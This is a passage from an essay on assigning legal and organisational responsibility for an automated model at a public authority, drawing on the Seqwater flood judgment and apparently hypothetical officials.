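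The same judgment limits how far a group can avoid liability by dividing its work. Seqwater argued that the plaintiff had not shown which of several successive breaches caused the damage. The judges thought it artificial to divide one course of conduct by shifts. Because the engineers worked together, all of them would have been liable for any breach, whoever was on duty. The judges also found it hard to imagine giving Seqwater less than half the liability, since it alone held the licence to control releases.

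Making one person responsible for everything also causes problems. If that person is Bell, he takes the blame for Clarke's untested data. If it is Dr Marsh, Clarke has less reason to test the data. The authority can keep all four people responsible and still give Joan's daughter one place to complain, because the authority as a whole owes her an answer and any compensation. Dr Marsh should answer for any failure that the table does not assign, since she can stop the model and change everyone else's duties.

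The authority could test the table before anyone gets hurt by giving the four officials the same 20 invented failures and asking them separately who would answer for each. If Clarke names Bell for an out-of-date household entry and Bell names Clarke, Dr Marsh should settle it before the first list runs.
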